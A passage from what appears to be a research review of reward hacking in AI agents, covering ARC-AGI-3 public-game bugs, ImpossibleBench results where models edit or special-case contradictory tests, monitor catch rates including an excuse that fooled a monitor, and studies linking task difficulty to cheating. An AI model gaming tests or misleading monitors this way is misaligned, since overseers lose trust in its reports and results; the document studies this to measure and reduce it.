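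Some 2026 agents archived knowledge instead of game states. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without a learned exploration policy or training on the test games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's paper prize for letting a model use code to search a full record of its observations and actions. According to ARC Prize, an entry that placed second in June used a simpler memory. It stopped clicking on a type of object after such clicks had repeatedly changed nothing.

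### Faults in the public games

*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reported that trivial strategies could "reach" all 25 of ARC-AGI-3's public games. Ten took a single blind action, five needed one probing action first, and eight needed one action repeated up to 200 times. But in the same paper, random play scored zero, and Liew's own agent, built on a very small language model, solved only four games. These results are hard to reconcile, so the trivial strategies probably don't finish the games in the way the benchmark requires.

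Liew also found a clearer fault, a bug in the software library's handling of missing coordinates that let an agent bypass 18 games in one step. An agent trained on the public games could learn to use this bug instead of playing. Official scores come from hidden games, which Liew considers the only genuine test. June's third-placed entrant also found that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard results.

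The ARC Prize Foundation had already seen signs of a different shortcut in its earlier puzzle benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in a puzzle although the prompt had not said which colours the numbers stood for. The foundation concluded that the model's training data included many such puzzles. It now argues that hidden tests should differ in kind from public examples, for much the same reason that Atari researchers introduced sticky actions.

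### Tests that contradict the instructions

In ordinary coding tasks, it is often hard to tell an exploit from an honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests to contradict the written instructions in 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing bugs in real software, and 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench.

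In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result, for example that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were faulty, so every pass violated the instructions. Here the tests are the written reward $R$ and the instructions express the intended reward $R^*$, and no program can satisfy both.

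GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Models either edited the tests or wrote code that treated them as special cases. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent other kinds of cheating.

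Several changes to the setup had large effects on the cheating rate.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of loosest, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback, SWE-bench | average of all models | 33% | 38% |

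All these figures are for the conflicting versions. On the original problems, scores did not differ significantly between the four prompts that the researchers compared on LiveCodeBench. As with Motif's reworded prompt, someone who looked only at ordinary scores would have thought the prompts interchangeable.

Zhong and his co-authors also had language models review records of the successful attempts. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the instructions and explained that it was needed for compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

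### Harder tasks and more exploits

If $p$ is the chance of an exploit and $q$ is the chance of an honest solution, the exploit comes first with probability $p/(p+q)$. A harder task lowers $q$, so exploits should come first more often unless $p$ falls too.

The most direct evidence is Roth and colleagues' finding that models cheated more as text games got harder. They tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each combination. In a separate test, making the exploits harder to find lowered the exploit rate, as the formula also predicts. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated less when told this.

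In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, which seems to contradict this. But $q$ is zero for every task in the benchmark, so difficulty can affect only $p$. Zhong and his co-authors point out that a model may need to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it. Difficulty can thus lower the chances of both an exploit and an honest solution, and the exploit rate depends on which falls more.

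*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 coding tasks, running each model three times per task. More models tended to attempt exploits on tasks where rewards varied more. The study treats this variation as a sign of difficulty. But a pass-or-fail reward varies most when half the attempts pass and not at all when none do, so a task that no model could solve would not count as hard. An exploit that works only some of the time would also increase the variation.

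Failure may make a model more likely to cheat. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to identify, in three models, a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this signal rose over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing the signal moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but reducing it further made the model misread failed tests as passes. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was no higher before cheating than before an honest failure, so it cannot be used as a general warning of cheating.

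These studies tested finished models, whereas *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens during training. The researchers gave a model a hint to the answer as a loophole and varied how many steps it took to decode. With a direct hint, the model reached almost the highest possible reward within a few training steps. With hints that took one, two or three steps to decode, it needed progressively longer, but it reached that level every time because the honest solution was still harder than the exploit.

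Wang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the loophole, not the difficulty of the task. A better test of the idea, which none of these studies ran, would keep the loophole fixed, train models on easier and harder versions of the same task, and count how often training ends in the exploit.

### Pass-or-fail and detailed rewards

A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for intermediate steps, so an agent can't exploit them, for example by lifting a brick without stacking it. But on a hard problem, almost all the passes the agent learns from can be exploits. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of passing through an exploit and a 0.1% chance of passing by solving the problem. If attempts are sampled in groups of 16, about 16% of groups contain a pass, and 10 out of 11 passes are exploits. In the other groups every attempt fails, so those groups have no effect on training.

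Rewarding the share of tests passed would let the model learn from a genuine attempt that passes three tests out of ten instead of two. It would also reward a program that passes three tests only by recognising them. The coding experiment mentioned in the discussion of robot rewards found no significant difference between the two kinds of reward, so there is little evidence that either is safer in general.

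FR3E avoids part of this trade-off. It estimates how useful each stretch of a solution is by running the same pass-or-fail check on many endings. This gives the model more detailed feedback without adding a second criterion that could contain its own mistakes. But any fault in the check remains, and FR3E would help the model learn to exploit it. A pass-or-fail reward is safer when the model has to match a numerical answer it can't see than when it has to pass visible programming tests, which are much easier to fool.

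### Finding an exploit and using it

Neither Lu et al. nor Zheng et al. report how often their methods find exploits, so there is no direct measurement of whether better exploration makes exploits more or less common. Indirect evidence mostly suggests that it makes them more common. In ImpossibleBench, extra tools and multiple submissions with feedback each raised both honest performance and cheating on SWE-bench. Roth et al. found that models often played several games before they discovered an exploit, so a short test can miss it.

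Better search may speed up the discovery of exploits and legitimate solutions equally, leaving the proportion of exploits unchanged. The proportion falls only if better search speeds up the discovery of legitimate solutions more, as it might when a problem is difficult but its tests are sound.

Unlike Atari agents, language models may recognise an exploit and not use it. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. *Coding or Cheating?* likewise concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. ImpossibleBench's strictest prompt nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on LiveCodeBench without making the exploits harder to find.
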